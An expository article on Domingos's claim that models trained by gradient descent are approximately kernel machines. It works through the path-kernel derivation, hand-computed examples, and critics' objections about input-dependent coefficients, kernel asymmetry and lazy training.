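# Objections to the claim that gradient-trained models are approximately kernel machines

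## The theorem and what it was taken to show

A kernel machine is a machine-learning model that keeps its training examples and predicts by measuring how similar a new input is to each of them. Neural networks, the models behind most current artificial intelligence, are usually thought to work differently. Training is supposed to distil the examples into learned numbers that encode useful features of the data, after which the examples can be discarded. On 30 November 2020, Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, posted a paper whose title states its claim: *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*. The claim is very broad, because practically every neural network is trained by some variant of gradient descent.

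The proof is short and uses only the chain rule and integration, and later authors have reproduced it line by line. The dispute is over what it means. Domingos took it to show that trained networks work from stored examples. His critics answer that the formula he proved lacks some of the defining properties of a kernel machine. Both positions depend on a few definitions and on the last line of the proof.

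### Models, losses and gradient descent

A model is a function f(x, w) of an input x and a list of adjustable numbers w, called weights. The input can be an image written as a list of pixel values, a sentence, or just a number. In the simplest case, the output is a single number, such as a predicted price or a score for the label "dog". The straight line f(x, w) = w₁x + w₂ is a model whose weights are the slope and the intercept. A neural network chains many simple functions together in layers. *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (Courtois, Morel and Arias, 2022) gives the number of its weights as millions or billions.

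Each training example pairs an input xᵢ with a target yᵢ, the output the model should give. A loss function measures how wrong the model is on one example, commonly as half the squared error, ½(output − target)². The total loss L(w) is the sum of these losses over all the examples, and it depends only on the weights w because the examples are fixed.

The loss derivative L′ᵢ, which appears throughout the theorem, is the rate at which the loss on example i changes with the model's output on that example. For half the squared error, it is the output minus the target. If the output is 7 and the target is 10, the loss derivative is −3, and the minus sign means that a higher output would lower the loss.

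Gradient descent lowers the total loss in small steps. The gradient ∇L is the list of partial derivatives of L, one for each weight, where a partial derivative is the ordinary derivative with all the other weights held still. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so each step moves the weights the opposite way:

w(new) = w(old) − ε ∇L(w(old))

ε is the step size, or learning rate, which Courtois and colleagues say typically ranges from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹. Training stops after many thousands of such steps, and computing f(x, w) for any input then no longer requires the training examples.

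### What counts as a kernel machine

An ordinary kernel machine stops working after that deletion. *Kernel methods in machine learning* (Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola, 2008), a standard review, begins with a classifier that sorts inputs into two classes, plus and minus, and is simple enough to run by hand. For a new input, it computes the average similarity to the stored plus examples, subtracts the average similarity to the stored minus examples, adds a constant, and answers "plus" if the result is positive.

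The similarity can be measured with the Gaussian kernel, K(x, x′) = exp(−|x − x′|² / 2σ²). It equals 1 when the two inputs coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the width σ. Suppose σ is 1 and there are only two stored examples, a plus at 1 and a minus at 4, which makes the constant 0. For a new input at 2, the similarity is about 0.61 to the plus example and about 0.14 to the minus example, so the output is 0.47 and the answer is "plus". At 3 the two similarities swap and the answer is "minus". At 10 both similarities are below one in ten million, so the output is practically zero, as it is for any input far from the stored examples. The rule cannot run without the two stored points, because each prediction uses the distance to both. As Hofmann and colleagues note, the time for one prediction grows in proportion to the number of terms in the sum.

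"Similarity" has an exact meaning here. A kernel K(x, x′) is a function of two inputs that equals a dot product of their features:

K(x, x′) = Φ(x) · Φ(x′)

Φ turns an input into a list of numbers, its features, and the dot product multiplies two such lists entry by entry and adds the results. A kernel is therefore symmetric, meaning that K(x, x′) = K(x′, x). It is also positive semi-definite, meaning that for any inputs x₁, …, xₙ and any numbers c₁, …, cₙ, the sum of cᵢcⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs is never negative, because that sum is the squared length of the combined list c₁Φ(x₁) + … + cₙΦ(xₙ). Conversely, any symmetric, positive semi-definite function is a dot product of some features, though the list of features may have to be infinitely long, as it is for the Gaussian kernel.

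The definition of the whole machine is equally strict. Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, define a kernel machine as a model of the form

f(x) = b + Σᵢ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

where Σᵢ means a sum over all the training examples, K is a symmetric positive semi-definite kernel, the coefficients aᵢ are numbers that do not depend on x, and the bias term b is a constant. Once training has fixed the coefficients, nothing on the right-hand side varies from one input to the next except the similarities. In the two-point classifier the coefficients are 1 and −1, and they are 1 and −1 for every input that anyone might try.

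Constant coefficients also have a basis in theory. Hofmann and colleagues review the representer theorem, by which the best solution to a large class of learning problems has this form, with one constant for each training example, even if the space of candidate functions is infinite-dimensional. The order in which the kernel and coefficients are set matters too. According to Courtois and colleagues, in most applications a person first chooses the kernel by hand to suit the data, and an optimization algorithm then sets the coefficients.

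### The derivation

Domingos starts from gradient descent with very small steps. Move the old weights to the left of the update rule and divide by ε, and the rule becomes

(w(new) − w(old)) / ε = −∇L(w(old))

If ε counts as a short stretch of time, the left-hand side is a change in the weights divided by the time it took. Let ε shrink to zero and it turns into a derivative:

dw/dt = −∇L(w)

Gradient flow is the continuous path that the weights follow in the limit as the step size goes to zero. It runs from the starting weights w(0) to the final weights w(T), where T is the time at which training stops.

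Now take any input x, whether or not it is in the training set, and ask how the model's output on it changes as the weights move along this curve. Write fₜ(x) for the output at time t. The output depends on the weights and the weights depend on time, so by the chain rule

dfₜ(x)/dt = Σⱼ (∂f(x)/∂wⱼ)(dwⱼ/dt) = ∇f(x) · dw/dt

Here ∇f(x) is the gradient of the model's output at x with respect to the weights. It records how sensitive the output on this one input is to each weight. Gradient flow supplies the other factor:

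dfₜ(x)/dt = −∇f(x) · ∇L

The training examples enter at the next line, through the additivity of the loss. Since L is a sum of one error per example, its gradient is a sum of one gradient per example. The error on example i depends on the weights only through the output f(xᵢ), so the chain rule splits its gradient into the loss derivative L′ᵢ(t) times ∇f(xᵢ). Hence

dfₜ(x)/dt = −Σᵢ L′ᵢ(t) ∇f(x) · ∇f(xᵢ)

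The dot product at the end is the tangent kernel:

Kₜ(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′), with both gradients taken at the weights of time t

The tangent kernel is a true kernel because it is a dot product of features, where the features of an input are the model's gradient with respect to the weights at that input. For example, the straight line w₁x + w₂ has gradient (x, 1) at x, so its tangent kernel is xx′ + 1. For the inputs 2 and 3 the kernel is 7, so if the weights move by a small multiple δ of the gradient at 3, the output at 2 rises by 7δ. For −2 and 3 the kernel is −5, so the same weight change lowers the output at −2 by 5δ. The tangent kernel therefore measures how much a weight change made for one input affects the output at another. The straight line's kernel never changes because it doesn't contain the weights. In a neural network the gradients do contain the weights, so the kernel changes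 during training.

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced the name in *Neural Tangent Kernel* and proved that, in a suitably scaled network, the kernel stays constant during training in the limit of infinitely wide layers. Domingos wanted a result for networks of any size, so he had to let the kernel change.

With this notation, the output changes at the rate −Σᵢ L′ᵢ(t) Kₜ(x, xᵢ). Courtois and colleagues point out that the time derivative of the network is therefore exactly a kernel machine at each instant, even under the strict definition, because the kernel is a proper kernel, the coefficients −L′ᵢ(t) do not depend on x, and the bias term is zero. If the output on a training example is too low, its loss derivative is negative, and the example pushes the output up at every input whose gradient has a positive dot product with its own.

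All that is left is to add up the changes. Integrating from time 0 to time T gives

f(x) = f₀(x) − Σᵢ ∫ L′ᵢ(t) Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt

where f₀(x) is the output of the untrained model. This line, the integral formula, is the most solid thing in the whole affair. For gradient flow it is exact. There is no assumption about the width of the network or its architecture, and none that training has converged, since T can be any moment. (If the total loss is an average over N examples instead of a sum, a factor 1/N appears in front of the Σ and nothing else changes.) The one real condition is that the output must be differentiable with respect to the weights. Courtois and colleagues accordingly confine their version of the proof to smooth activation functions, the simple nonlinear functions inside a network. That leaves out the widely used ReLU, max(0, x), which has a kink at zero.

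The integral formula does not yet have the shape of a kernel machine, because the loss derivative sits inside the integral, tangled up with the kernel. Domingos separates the two with one more step. He defines the path kernel as the tangent kernel accumulated over the whole of training:

K(x, x′) = ∫ Kₜ(x, x′) dt

This too is a kernel, since sums of kernels, and limits of such sums, are again kernels, and an integral is a limit of sums. He then multiplies and divides each term of the integral formula by the path kernel between x and xᵢ, which is legitimate wherever that number is not zero. The result is

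f(x) = f₀(x) + Σᵢ aᵢ(x) K(x, xᵢ), with aᵢ(x) = −∫ L′ᵢ(t) Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt / ∫ Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt

The fraction is an average of the loss derivative over training, weighted by the tangent kernel at each moment. In the statement of the theorem, Domingos writes the coefficients and the bias term as plain aᵢ and b, which makes the formula look just like the definition of a kernel machine. Courtois and colleagues write aᵢ(x) and b(x) to show the dependence on the input. They find the x in the coefficients hard to interpret and suggest stopping the derivation one line earlier, at the integral formula. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, present that integral formula as Domingos' theorem.

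### What Domingos concluded

The abstract of the paper describes a kernel machine as a method that "simply memorizes the data" and uses it directly for prediction. Domingos stated the consequence for neural networks more bluntly in *Uncovering secrets of the "black box"*, an interview published by the Allen School, his university's computer science school. He said the paper shows that "all gradient descent does is memorize the training examples" and then compare new ones with them. His answer to colleagues who might resist this conclusion was that "a theorem is a theorem." He traced this kind of similarity-based learning to the 1950s and said he was somewhat shocked that deep learning amounts to no more than that.

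A convenient name for this claim is the stored-examples reading: a trained model holds its training examples and answers by matching the input against them. It faces an obvious difficulty, since a trained network is a list of weights, with no examples in sight. Domingos meets it with the idea of superposition. Integrate gradient flow for the weights themselves, without bringing in any new input, and the result is

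w(T) = w(0) − Σᵢ ∫ L′ᵢ(t) ∇f(xᵢ) dt

The final weights are the starting weights plus a contribution from each training example. Each contribution consists of that example's gradients along the path, scaled by its loss derivatives. In this sense, the weights contain all the examples, added together. In the interview, Domingos compared this to arithmetic. Because the terms in 3 × 5 + 3 × 7 + 3 × 9 share the multiplier 3, it is quicker to compute 3 × 21, where the 5, 7 and 9 are superposed in the 21.

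Domingos saw a large practical gain in this. A million images of a million pixels each would take terabytes to store, and an ordinary kernel machine would have to go through all of them for each new prediction. A network only has to store its weights, and it makes each prediction in one pass. His slides for a talk on the theorem, *Deep Networks Are Kernel Machines*, include a diagram in which a box labelled "Model" compares the query with every training example, weights each comparison by its coefficient, and adds them up to give the answer.

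The conclusion that most challenged Domingos's own field was that there is, as he said in the interview, "not much representation learning going on inside these networks". Researchers commonly credit deep learning with discovering new ways of describing the data by itself, where older methods relied on features that people designed. Domingos doubted this because, in his view, the features are the gradients of a function that the network's designers fixed when they chose its architecture, and the network predicts using dot products of those features, as in any kernel machine. He said that how to get representation learning remains largely unsolved. He suggested looking for learning algorithms better than backpropagation, the standard way of computing the gradients, and mentioned his own work with combinatorial optimization as one direction.

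He still considered networks useful and distinctive. The architecture builds knowledge of the task into the kernel. A convolutional network for image recognition, for example, treats an object as the same wherever it appears in the picture, and that knowledge carries over to its kernel. Networks can also bring distant examples together into the same region, which makes complicated functions easier to learn. The slides call deep networks "just kernel machines with a particular kernel", and that particular kernel is much of what makes them interesting.

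Finally, the theorem was supposed to explain why networks are brittle. A kernel machine's predictions get worse away from the stored examples, as the Gaussian classifier's did at 10, so a network's should too. Domingos's example in the interview was an image classifier that mistakes a car for an ostrich after a minor change to the picture. The path kernel compares inputs by the model's gradients rather than by their pixels. Guo and colleagues point out that inputs can be far apart by ordinary measures but close in terms of the gradients, or the reverse, so a picture that is still close in pixels to other pictures of cars may in principle be far from them according to the kernel. Domingos compared a trained model to a piece of cheese, with its failures as the holes. He hoped that knowing the kernel would help locate the holes and show where a model needs new data or better protection against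 people who deliberately alter images to fool it.

### What Domingos conceded

Domingos is more careful in the paper than in the interview. In his remarks on the theorem, he acknowledges that the coefficients and the bias term depend on x, which they do not in ordinary kernel machines. The bias term depends on x because it is the output of the untrained model, and a network with random starting weights already gives different outputs for different inputs. In his slides, he defends the coefficients by saying that they depend on x, "but only through kernels". This accurately describes the formula for aᵢ(x), in which the loss derivatives belong to the training examples and the new input appears only inside the tangent kernels that compare it with them.

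Domingos also writes the result another way, with the loss derivative inside the kernel. The new kernel, the loss-weighted path kernel, is the integral of L′ᵢ(t) Kₜ(x, xᵢ), and every coefficient becomes −1 for all inputs and examples. A regularizer, a penalty included in the loss to constrain the weights, adds a term to the bias. He regards the extension to stochastic gradient descent, where each step uses only a random sample of the examples, as straightforward.

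Domingos is more guarded about step size. The theorem concerns the limit in which ε goes to zero, and the "approximately" in his title refers to the gap between that limit and real training. He assumes that the learning rate is small enough for the gap not to matter, and leaves open how closely models trained with larger steps resemble kernel machines. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *Second-Order Path Kernel Interpolation Formulas in Machine Learning*, have since treated his formula as the leading term of a longer one and derived the next term, which grows with the step size.

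Objections to the stored-examples reading start from three points. First, the formula's coefficients and bias term change with the input, so it does not meet the strict definition of a kernel machine. Second, the path kernel depends on the whole course of training, so it is known only once training ends, whereas an ordinary kernel machine starts from a kernel chosen in advance. Third, the proof assumes that training follows a smooth path of infinitely small steps, which no real optimizer takes.

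## A one-weight model worked by hand: coefficients that depend on the input

Ordinary kernel machines have constant coefficients, but Domingos concedes that the coefficients in his formula depend on the input. The importance of this difference is easier to judge from numbers than from the general formula, so this section uses a model with one weight and one training example, which is small enough to compute every term by hand.

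### Two steps of training

The model is

f(x; w) = wx + (w²/2)x²

which is a parabola through the origin whose slope and curvature both depend on the weight w. The training example is x = 1 with target 15/8, or 1.875. The loss is half the squared error, the step size is 4/15, and training starts at w = 0 and stops after two steps. The odd fractions only keep the arithmetic clean.

The gradient of the output with respect to the weight is x + wx², so the tangent kernel between a new input x and the training example is (x + wx²)(1 + w). At w = 0 the model outputs 0 everywhere, and the loss derivative is 0 − 1.875 = −1.875. The gradient at x = 1 is 1, so the first step increases the weight by (4/15) × 1.875 × 1 = 1/2. The model now outputs 0.625 at x = 1, so the loss derivative is −1.25 and the gradient is 1.5. The second step increases the weight by (4/15) × 1.25 × 1.5 = 1/2, to 1.

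| Step | Weight before the step | Output at x = 1 | Loss derivative | Tangent kernel between x and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −1.875 | x |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0.625 | −1.25 | 1.5x + 0.75x² |

With finite steps, the integrals in the theorem become sums in which the step size multiplies each term. The path kernel between x and the training example is therefore (4/15)(2.5x + 0.75x²). Multiplying each tangent kernel by minus its loss derivative before adding gives x + 0.25x², which is the formula's approximation to the trained model. (The model itself, at w = 1, is x + 0.5x². The missing 0.25x² is the price of two large steps where the proof assumes infinitely many small ones.) Domingos's coefficient is the second sum divided by the first:

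a(x) = (3.75 + 0.9375x) / (2.5 + 0.75x)

The theorem describes this number as an average of the negative loss derivative, so it should lie between the two values being averaged, 1.875 and 1.25.

| New input x | 1 | −2 | −3 | −10/3 | −3.5 | −4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient a(x) | 1.44 | 1.875 | 3.75 | undefined | −3.75 | 0 |

At x = 1 both tangent kernels are positive, so the coefficient is an ordinary weighted average of the loss derivatives. At x = −2 the tangent kernel of step 2 is zero, so only the loss derivative of step 1 counts. At x = −3 the tangent kernels are −3 and 2.25. Dividing them by their sum, −0.75, gives weights of 4 and −3, so the coefficient is 4 × 1.875 − 3 × 1.25 = 3.75, twice the larger loss derivative. This can happen because the weights need not be positive, as Courtois and colleagues remark in passing.

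At −10/3 the two tangent kernels cancel, so the path kernel is zero. But the weighted sum there is −5/9, which no coefficient times zero can equal. Just beyond that point, the coefficient is defined again but has the opposite sign.

Smaller steps don't make the coefficient independent of the input. If the weight follows gradient flow from 0 to 1, the integral formula gives the trained model exactly, x + 0.5x², and the path kernel with the training example is about 0.989x + 0.620x². The coefficient is then 0.93 at x = 1 and 0 at x = −2, even though the loss derivative stays at or below −0.375 throughout. Near x = −1.60, the path kernel is zero while the model outputs about −0.32. The problem therefore doesn't come from the approximation mentioned in Domingos's title.

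### A sum of kernel machines

With one training example, a constant coefficient and a constant bias term, the path kernel allows only multiples of 2.5x + 0.75x², plus a constant. The constant must be zero, because this expression and the target, x + 0.25x², are both zero at x = 0. The ratio of the number multiplying x² to the number multiplying x is 0.3 in the path kernel and 0.25 in the target, so no multiple of the kernel equals the target. For example, fixing the coefficient at 1.44, its value at x = 1, gives −0.29 at x = −3, where the target is −0.75.

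Each training step adds a function that is a kernel machine under the strict definition. Step 1 adds (4/15) × 1.875 × x = 0.5x. Step 2 adds (4/15) × 1.25 × (1.5x + 0.75x²) = 0.5x + 0.25x². The trained model is the sum of these two kernel machines, but it is not a single kernel machine with the path kernel, because both the coefficient and the kernel changed between the steps.

Bell and colleagues reach the same conclusion for networks of any size. They describe Domingos's construction as an ensemble of kernel machines with no single combined kernel to analyse, and they prove that a model trained for N steps is exactly such an ensemble with N members. Domingos comes close to this in the discussion at the end of *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, where he compares gradient descent to boosting, which builds a strong model by adding up many weak ones.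 In this comparison, the weak models are tangent kernel machines, and the loss derivatives weight the examples in each round. He calls the result a path kernel machine, but a sum of models of one kind need not be a model of that kind.

The trained model, x + 0.25x², still belongs to the path kernel's function space, which is the set of all weighted sums of the kernel's features. Here the features are, up to a constant factor, x from step 1 and x + 0.5x² from step 2, so the space contains every parabola through the origin. A kernel machine limited to its stored examples can produce far fewer functions, in this case only the multiples of a single function. A kernel machine with this path kernel can reproduce x + 0.25x² exactly, as 1.25 K(x, 1) − 0.3125 K(x, −2), but it has to store the input −2, which was never in the training data.

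The same geometry holds for a large network under gradient flow. The path kernel's features for an input are the model's gradients at that input at every moment of training, joined into one list. Training multiplies each example's gradient at each moment by the loss derivative at that moment, whereas a constant coefficient would multiply the whole list by one number. What the network learned therefore lies in the path kernel's function space but generally outside the span of the training examples. A standard kernel method working in that space would stay inside the span, by the representer theorem that Hofmann and colleagues review.

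The coefficients become constant in two cases. If the tangent kernel stays fixed, it cancels from the numerator and denominator of Domingos's fraction, leaving an unweighted average of the loss derivative over time. If the loss derivative stays fixed, it comes out of the integral.

If the definition of a kernel machine let the coefficients depend on the input, it would exclude almost nothing. For example, suppose the kernel is Gaussian with width 1 and the only stored example is at 1. If a(x) = cos x · exp((x − 1)²/2), then a(x)K(x, 1) equals cos x for every x. The same method produces any function, because the Gaussian kernel is never zero. Domingos's result therefore gives information about trained models only through its specific formula for aᵢ(x), not through its general form, and all of that information comes from the integral formula.

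### A kernel that keeps growing after the learning stops

Even constant coefficients can be hard to interpret. For example, the simpler model f(x; w) = wx can be trained by gradient flow from w = 0 on one example, x = 1 with target 2. The weight at time t is 2(1 − e⁻ᵗ), which rises quickly at first and then slowly approaches 2. The tangent kernel between an input x and the training example is always x, so the path kernel after time T is Tx. Domingos's coefficient is 2(1 − e⁻ᵀ)/T.

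| Training time T | Path kernel | Coefficient | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | 1.264 | 1.264x |
| 10 | 10x | 0.200 | 2.000x |
| 100 | 100x | 0.020 | 2.000x |

The coefficient does not depend on x, so at any finite time this is a genuine kernel machine. But between T = 10 and T = 100 the model hardly changes, while the path kernel, which measures similarity to the stored example, grows tenfold and the coefficient, which measures that example's importance, falls tenfold. Domingos describes gradient descent as ending when the gradient is zero. Gradient flow on this model reaches that point only in the limit of infinite time, where the path kernel diverges and the coefficient goes to zero, although their product converges.

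*The Quantum Path Kernel* (Incudini, Grossi and colleagues, 2022) describes a practical consequence of this for quantum neural networks, which are trainable circuits on a quantum computer. If training converges early, the later moments all contribute nearly the same tangent kernel and outweigh the earlier ones. The paper divides the path kernel by the training time, which corrects the scale. In the example, the kernel becomes x and the coefficient tends to 2. But if a model's tangent kernel changes during training, this average approaches the final tangent kernel as training time grows, and the path taken to reach it has less and less effect.

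They also propose a variant that compares the tangent kernels at the two ends of a stretch of training. If the two are highly correlated, it keeps only that pair. Otherwise, it splits the stretch in half and repeats the comparison. The resulting kernel is less lopsided, but Domingos's theorem gives coefficients only for the full path kernel.

### What it means to enter "only through kernels"

Domingos takes this defence of his coefficients further in the paper than in his slides. The theorem holds for any input, including the training examples. Leaving aside the untrained model, the outputs on those examples therefore also depend on the training inputs only through kernels, and so do the loss derivatives.

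This is correct, and it is a real restriction. In the one-weight model, the formula's output at x depends on the similarity of x to the training example at step 1 and at step 2. The path kernel keeps only the sum of these two similarities. At x = 0 both are 0, and at x = −10/3 they are −3.33 and 3.33, which also sum to 0. A kernel machine with the path kernel and one stored example must therefore give the same output at both inputs, but the formula gives 0 at x = 0 and −0.56 at x = −10/3. The defence therefore supports a claim about the whole history of tangent kernels, which is weaker than the claim in the paper's title.

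Domingos adds that the coefficients play a role similar to the example weights in a support vector machine, the best-known kind of kernel machine, since examples to which the loss was more sensitive during training count for more. In a support vector machine, however, each example has the same weight for every input. The one example in the table has weight 3.75 for an input at −3 and −3.75 for an input at −3.5, so we can't say how much it counts in general.

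Courtois and colleagues advise stopping at the integral formula, which removes the odd values because it doesn't divide by a path kernel. Nothing blows up at −10/3, where step 1 contributes −1.67 and step 2 contributes 1.11. In the model wx, the integral settles at 2x. They describe the result as almost identical to a standard kernel machine, except that the bias term depends on the input and the kernel is integrated over time.

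That second exception is bigger than it sounds. The coefficient is inside the integral, so every example has a separate coefficient for every moment of training. In one experiment, Courtois and colleagues trained a small network for 10,000 steps on 1,024 points to distinguish points on a circle from points in a disc inside it. By their formula for its size, the network has 151 weights, while the sum over examples and steps has more than ten million terms. The sum correctly describes how the network came to give its answers, but it is not a compact description of the network.

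### Moving the loss derivative into the kernel

Domingos's other solution is the loss-weighted path kernel, but taken literally, it is not a kernel. In the one-weight example, the loss-weighted similarity of the training input to itself is −1.25, whereas the dot product of a list of features with itself is never negative. This is easily fixed by using the size of the loss derivative in the kernel and putting its sign into the coefficient.

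This works fully for the one-weight model. The new kernel is (4/15)(1.875K₁ + 1.25K₂), where K₁ and K₂ are the tangent kernels at steps 1 and 2. Both multipliers are positive, so this is a proper kernel. The coefficient is 1, and the result is x + 0.25x². The new kernel also stops the endless growth in the model wx, because moments when the loss derivative is nearly zero add almost nothing.

With a second training example, the loss-weighted kernel is no longer symmetric, as a dot product must be. Suppose the same parabola model starts at w = 0 and trains with step size 0.1 on two examples, x = 1 with target 1 and x = 2 with target 2. The loss derivatives are −1 and −2 at step 1. The weight then moves to 1/2, and they become −0.375 and −0.5 at step 2. The tangent kernel between the inputs 1 and 2 is 2 at step 1 and 6 at step 2. The loss-weighted kernel multiplies these values by the stored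 example's negated loss derivatives, then sums them and scales by the step size. For a new input at 1 and the stored example at 2, this gives 0.1 × (2 × 2 + 0.5 × 6) = 0.7. For a new input at 2 and the stored example at 1, it gives 0.1 × (1 × 2 + 0.375 × 6) = 0.425. The function is also undefined for two new inputs, because neither has a loss derivative to use.

Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *On the Equivalence between Neural Network and Support Vector Machine*, developed this approach into their own theorem. They say that Domingos's weights and bias depend on the input, and warn that the result can be much more complex than a typical kernel machine. Their theorem assumes that the loss derivative on each example keeps its sign throughout training, so each example's coefficient is fixed at 1 or −1 from the start and is the same for all inputs.

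Two common classifier losses, the hinge loss max(0, 1 − yz) and the logistic loss log(1 + e⁻ʸᶻ), satisfy the condition for labels y of 1 or −1 and output z. Both either move the output in the direction of the label's sign or leave it unchanged, so each example's coefficient is its label. With squared error, the loss derivative can change sign during training. In the two-example model, the parabola fits the example at 2 when w is 0.618 and the example at 1 when w is 0.732. Gradient flow passes 0.618 before settling between the two values, so the loss derivative on the example at 2 changes from negative to positive.

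Keeping the sign doesn't restore the symmetry, as Chen and colleagues point out. In a remark beneath their theorem, they say the kernel is symmetric only if the size of the loss derivative is also constant, and they restrict it to such cases. Their example is early training with the hinge loss from an initial output of zero, when the loss derivative is −y on every example. They kept to this restriction when they used the theorem to bound a network's error on new data, computing the bound only for the initial stage of training. The network had 100 hidden units and learned to separate handwritten zeros from ones using 1,000 images. Bell and colleagues later made the same asymmetry their main objection to the construction.

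The asymmetry matters because the theory of kernel methods, including the bound that Chen and colleagues wanted, assumes that the kernel is a dot product. It is less of a problem for the looser idea that each training example has some influence on each answer, since influence can be stronger in one direction than in the other. But the stored-examples reading was supposed to explain answers by the similarity between inputs, and a number that depends on how badly the model was doing on the stored example is hardly a measure of similarity.

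For squared error, Bell and colleagues conclude that they cannot separate the loss derivative from the kernel, because the derivative changes whenever the output does. They leave open which other conditions would reduce the ensemble to a single kernel machine. For classifiers, they avoid the problem by choosing where the network ends and the loss begins so that the loss derivative stays constant.

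The main result of Chen and colleagues relies on the other favourable case, the fixed tangent kernel of an infinitely wide network. They prove that such a network, trained with the hinge loss and a penalty on its last layer, follows exactly the same course as a support vector machine with that kernel. The trained network is therefore a kernel machine with constant coefficients. In a test on 128 images of handwritten zeros and ones, the outputs of a three-layer network 10,000 units wide closely tracked those of the support vector machine, and did so more closely than those of a narrower network.

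### Is the model class settled?

Incudini and colleagues write that it "remains a matter of discussion" whether Domingos's form is a more general class of models than kernel machines. They also call the two clearly equivalent for infinitely small learning rates, citing Chen and colleagues. That second claim is too strong, because the parabola model's coefficient still depends on the input under gradient flow, where the steps are infinitely small. Chen and colleagues themselves limit the equivalence to loss derivatives of constant size.

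The method Incudini and colleagues used avoids the dispute because it keeps the path kernel but discards Domingos's coefficients. They trained a quantum neural network, recorded its path kernel, and used that kernel in a support vector machine, which fitted its own constant coefficients. The task was to label noisy points by the product of the signs of two of their coordinates, a problem on which methods with fixed kernels do badly. With deep circuits and little noise, the path kernel classified new points better than the tangent kernel.

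A machine built this way fully meets the strict definition, but it is a new model and generally computes a different function from the network that supplied the kernel. In the one-weight example, fitting the path kernel to the target at x = 1 gives about 1.44x + 0.43x², while the trained model is x + 0.5x².

### The bias term

The bias term caused no problem in these examples because the models started at w = 0, where the output is zero for all inputs. If the parabola model starts at w = 1/2, the bias term is 0.5x + 0.125x², which doesn't depend on the training data. Domingos calls this term the prior model and treats the final model as the sum of the prior and what gradient descent learned. But a kernel machine plus an arbitrary function is not a kernel machine, and with no training (T = 0) the formula holds for any function, because the bias term is the whole model.

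This departure from the definition is the easiest to fix, at least for a network trained from scratch. Chen and colleagues subtract the network's initial outputs, so that its output starts at zero. Bell and colleagues set the last layer's weights to zero at the start, which gives every input the same initial output and makes the bias a true constant. They note that using a constant when the initial outputs vary makes the formula inexact, but that small starting weights keep the error small.

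A weight penalty can also shrink the bias term. Chen and colleagues penalise only the last layer. Because the output is linear in those weights, the penalty pulls it towards zero at every input at a rate λ, where λ is the penalty's strength. The bias term becomes e^(−λT) f₀(x), which is less than 1 per cent of the initial output once λT reaches 5. The same exponential decay gives the early moments of training less weight in their kernel.

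None of this suits a model that begins training with useful knowledge. When developers fine-tune an existing model on a small set of new examples, f₀(x) is the existing model, and most of what the final model can do may come from it. Subtracting it or letting it decay would remove that ability. When applied to the fine-tuning run alone, the formula sums over the new examples and leaves everything the model learned earlier in the bias term.

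## Networks before and after training: a kernel known only when training ends

An ordinary kernel machine starts from a chosen kernel, and the second stage, finding the coefficients, is easy in a precise sense. Kernel ridge regression, a standard method, minimises the squared error on the training examples plus a penalty on large weights for the kernel's features. If K is the table of kernel values between all pairs of training inputs, y the list of targets and λ the strength of the penalty, the coefficients are

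a = (K + λI)⁻¹ y

where I is the identity matrix. The problem is convex, which means that its error surface has a single valley, so any sound method reaches the same answer. Kernel theory also offers bounds on the error on new data. The standard bounds assume that the targets played no part in the choice of kernel, or they charge extra for the freedom used in choosing it.

The path kernel can be computed only after training, and it depends on the targets because the weights do. In the parabola model of the previous section, with two steps and a target of 1.875, the path kernel between x and the training example was (4/15)(2.5x + 0.75x²). With a target of 0, the weight would never have moved, and the path kernel would have been (4/15)(2x). At x = −2, the kernel is −0.53 with the first target and −1.07 with the second. The value of a Gaussian kernel between −2 and 1 does not depend on the targets.

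Critics therefore object that the theorem cannot be used to predict what a network will learn, and that the guarantees of kernel theory do not carry over to it. Some readers have assumed that these guarantees do carry over. *Every Model is Kernel Ridge Regression* (2025), a blog post that reproduces Domingos's proof, concludes that the result "justifies the use of kernel methods in the analysis of deep learning models", whether or not the models' kernels stay fixed.

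That inference needs more than the theorem, as a short construction shows. Let g be any function that is not zero at some training input x₁, and define K(x, x′) = g(x)g(x′). This is a valid kernel whose only feature is g. The kernel machine with coefficient 1/g(x₁) on x₁, and 0 on all other examples, outputs exactly g(x). Its coefficients are constant and its bias term is zero, so it meets the strict definition. If we may choose the kernel after seeing the finished model, practically every function is a kernel machine, including one fitted to pure noise, so being a kernel machine guarantees nothing by itself. Domingos's kernel is far less arbitrary, because the model's gradients determine it, but any guarantee would have to come from how those gradients behave during training.

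### When the kernel stands still

In the lazy regime, the tangent kernel hardly changes during training, so it is known at the start. The infinitely wide networks of Jacot and colleagues are the limiting case, and a small example shows how width has this effect. Take a network with m hidden units and no nonlinearity:

f(x) = (u₁v₁ + … + uₘvₘ) x / √m

Every u starts at 1, half of the v's start at 1 and the other half at −1, so the output starts at 0. The tangent kernel is S·xx′, where S is the sum of all the squared weights divided by m, and S starts at 2. Now train by gradient flow on one example, x = 1 with target y, and write z for the output there. The output changes at the rate −(z − y)S, and S changes at the rate −4(z − y)z/m. Dividing one rate by the other removes the error z − y, and integrating gives

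S = 2√(1 + z²/m)

With a target of 2, the kernel therefore changes as follows.

| Hidden units m | S before training | S after training | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2.83 | 41% |
| 100 | 2 | 2.04 | 2% |
| 10,000 | 2 | 2.0004 | 0.02% |

In the widest network, each weight changes by only about a hundredth, but the changes across ten thousand units add up to bring the output to 2.

If the kernel stays fixed during training, we can use it to predict how the error will fall. In the widest network, the error shrinks almost exactly as e⁻²ᵗ, a rate we know before training begins. The path kernel after time T is T times the starting kernel, so Domingos's coefficients are constant as well. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) explains that training a network is a highly non-convex problem, but training a wide enough one is close to a convex problem with a known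 kernel, which researchers can use to study the network's error on new data. They often don't build a network at all, because they can compute the infinite-width kernel from a formula.

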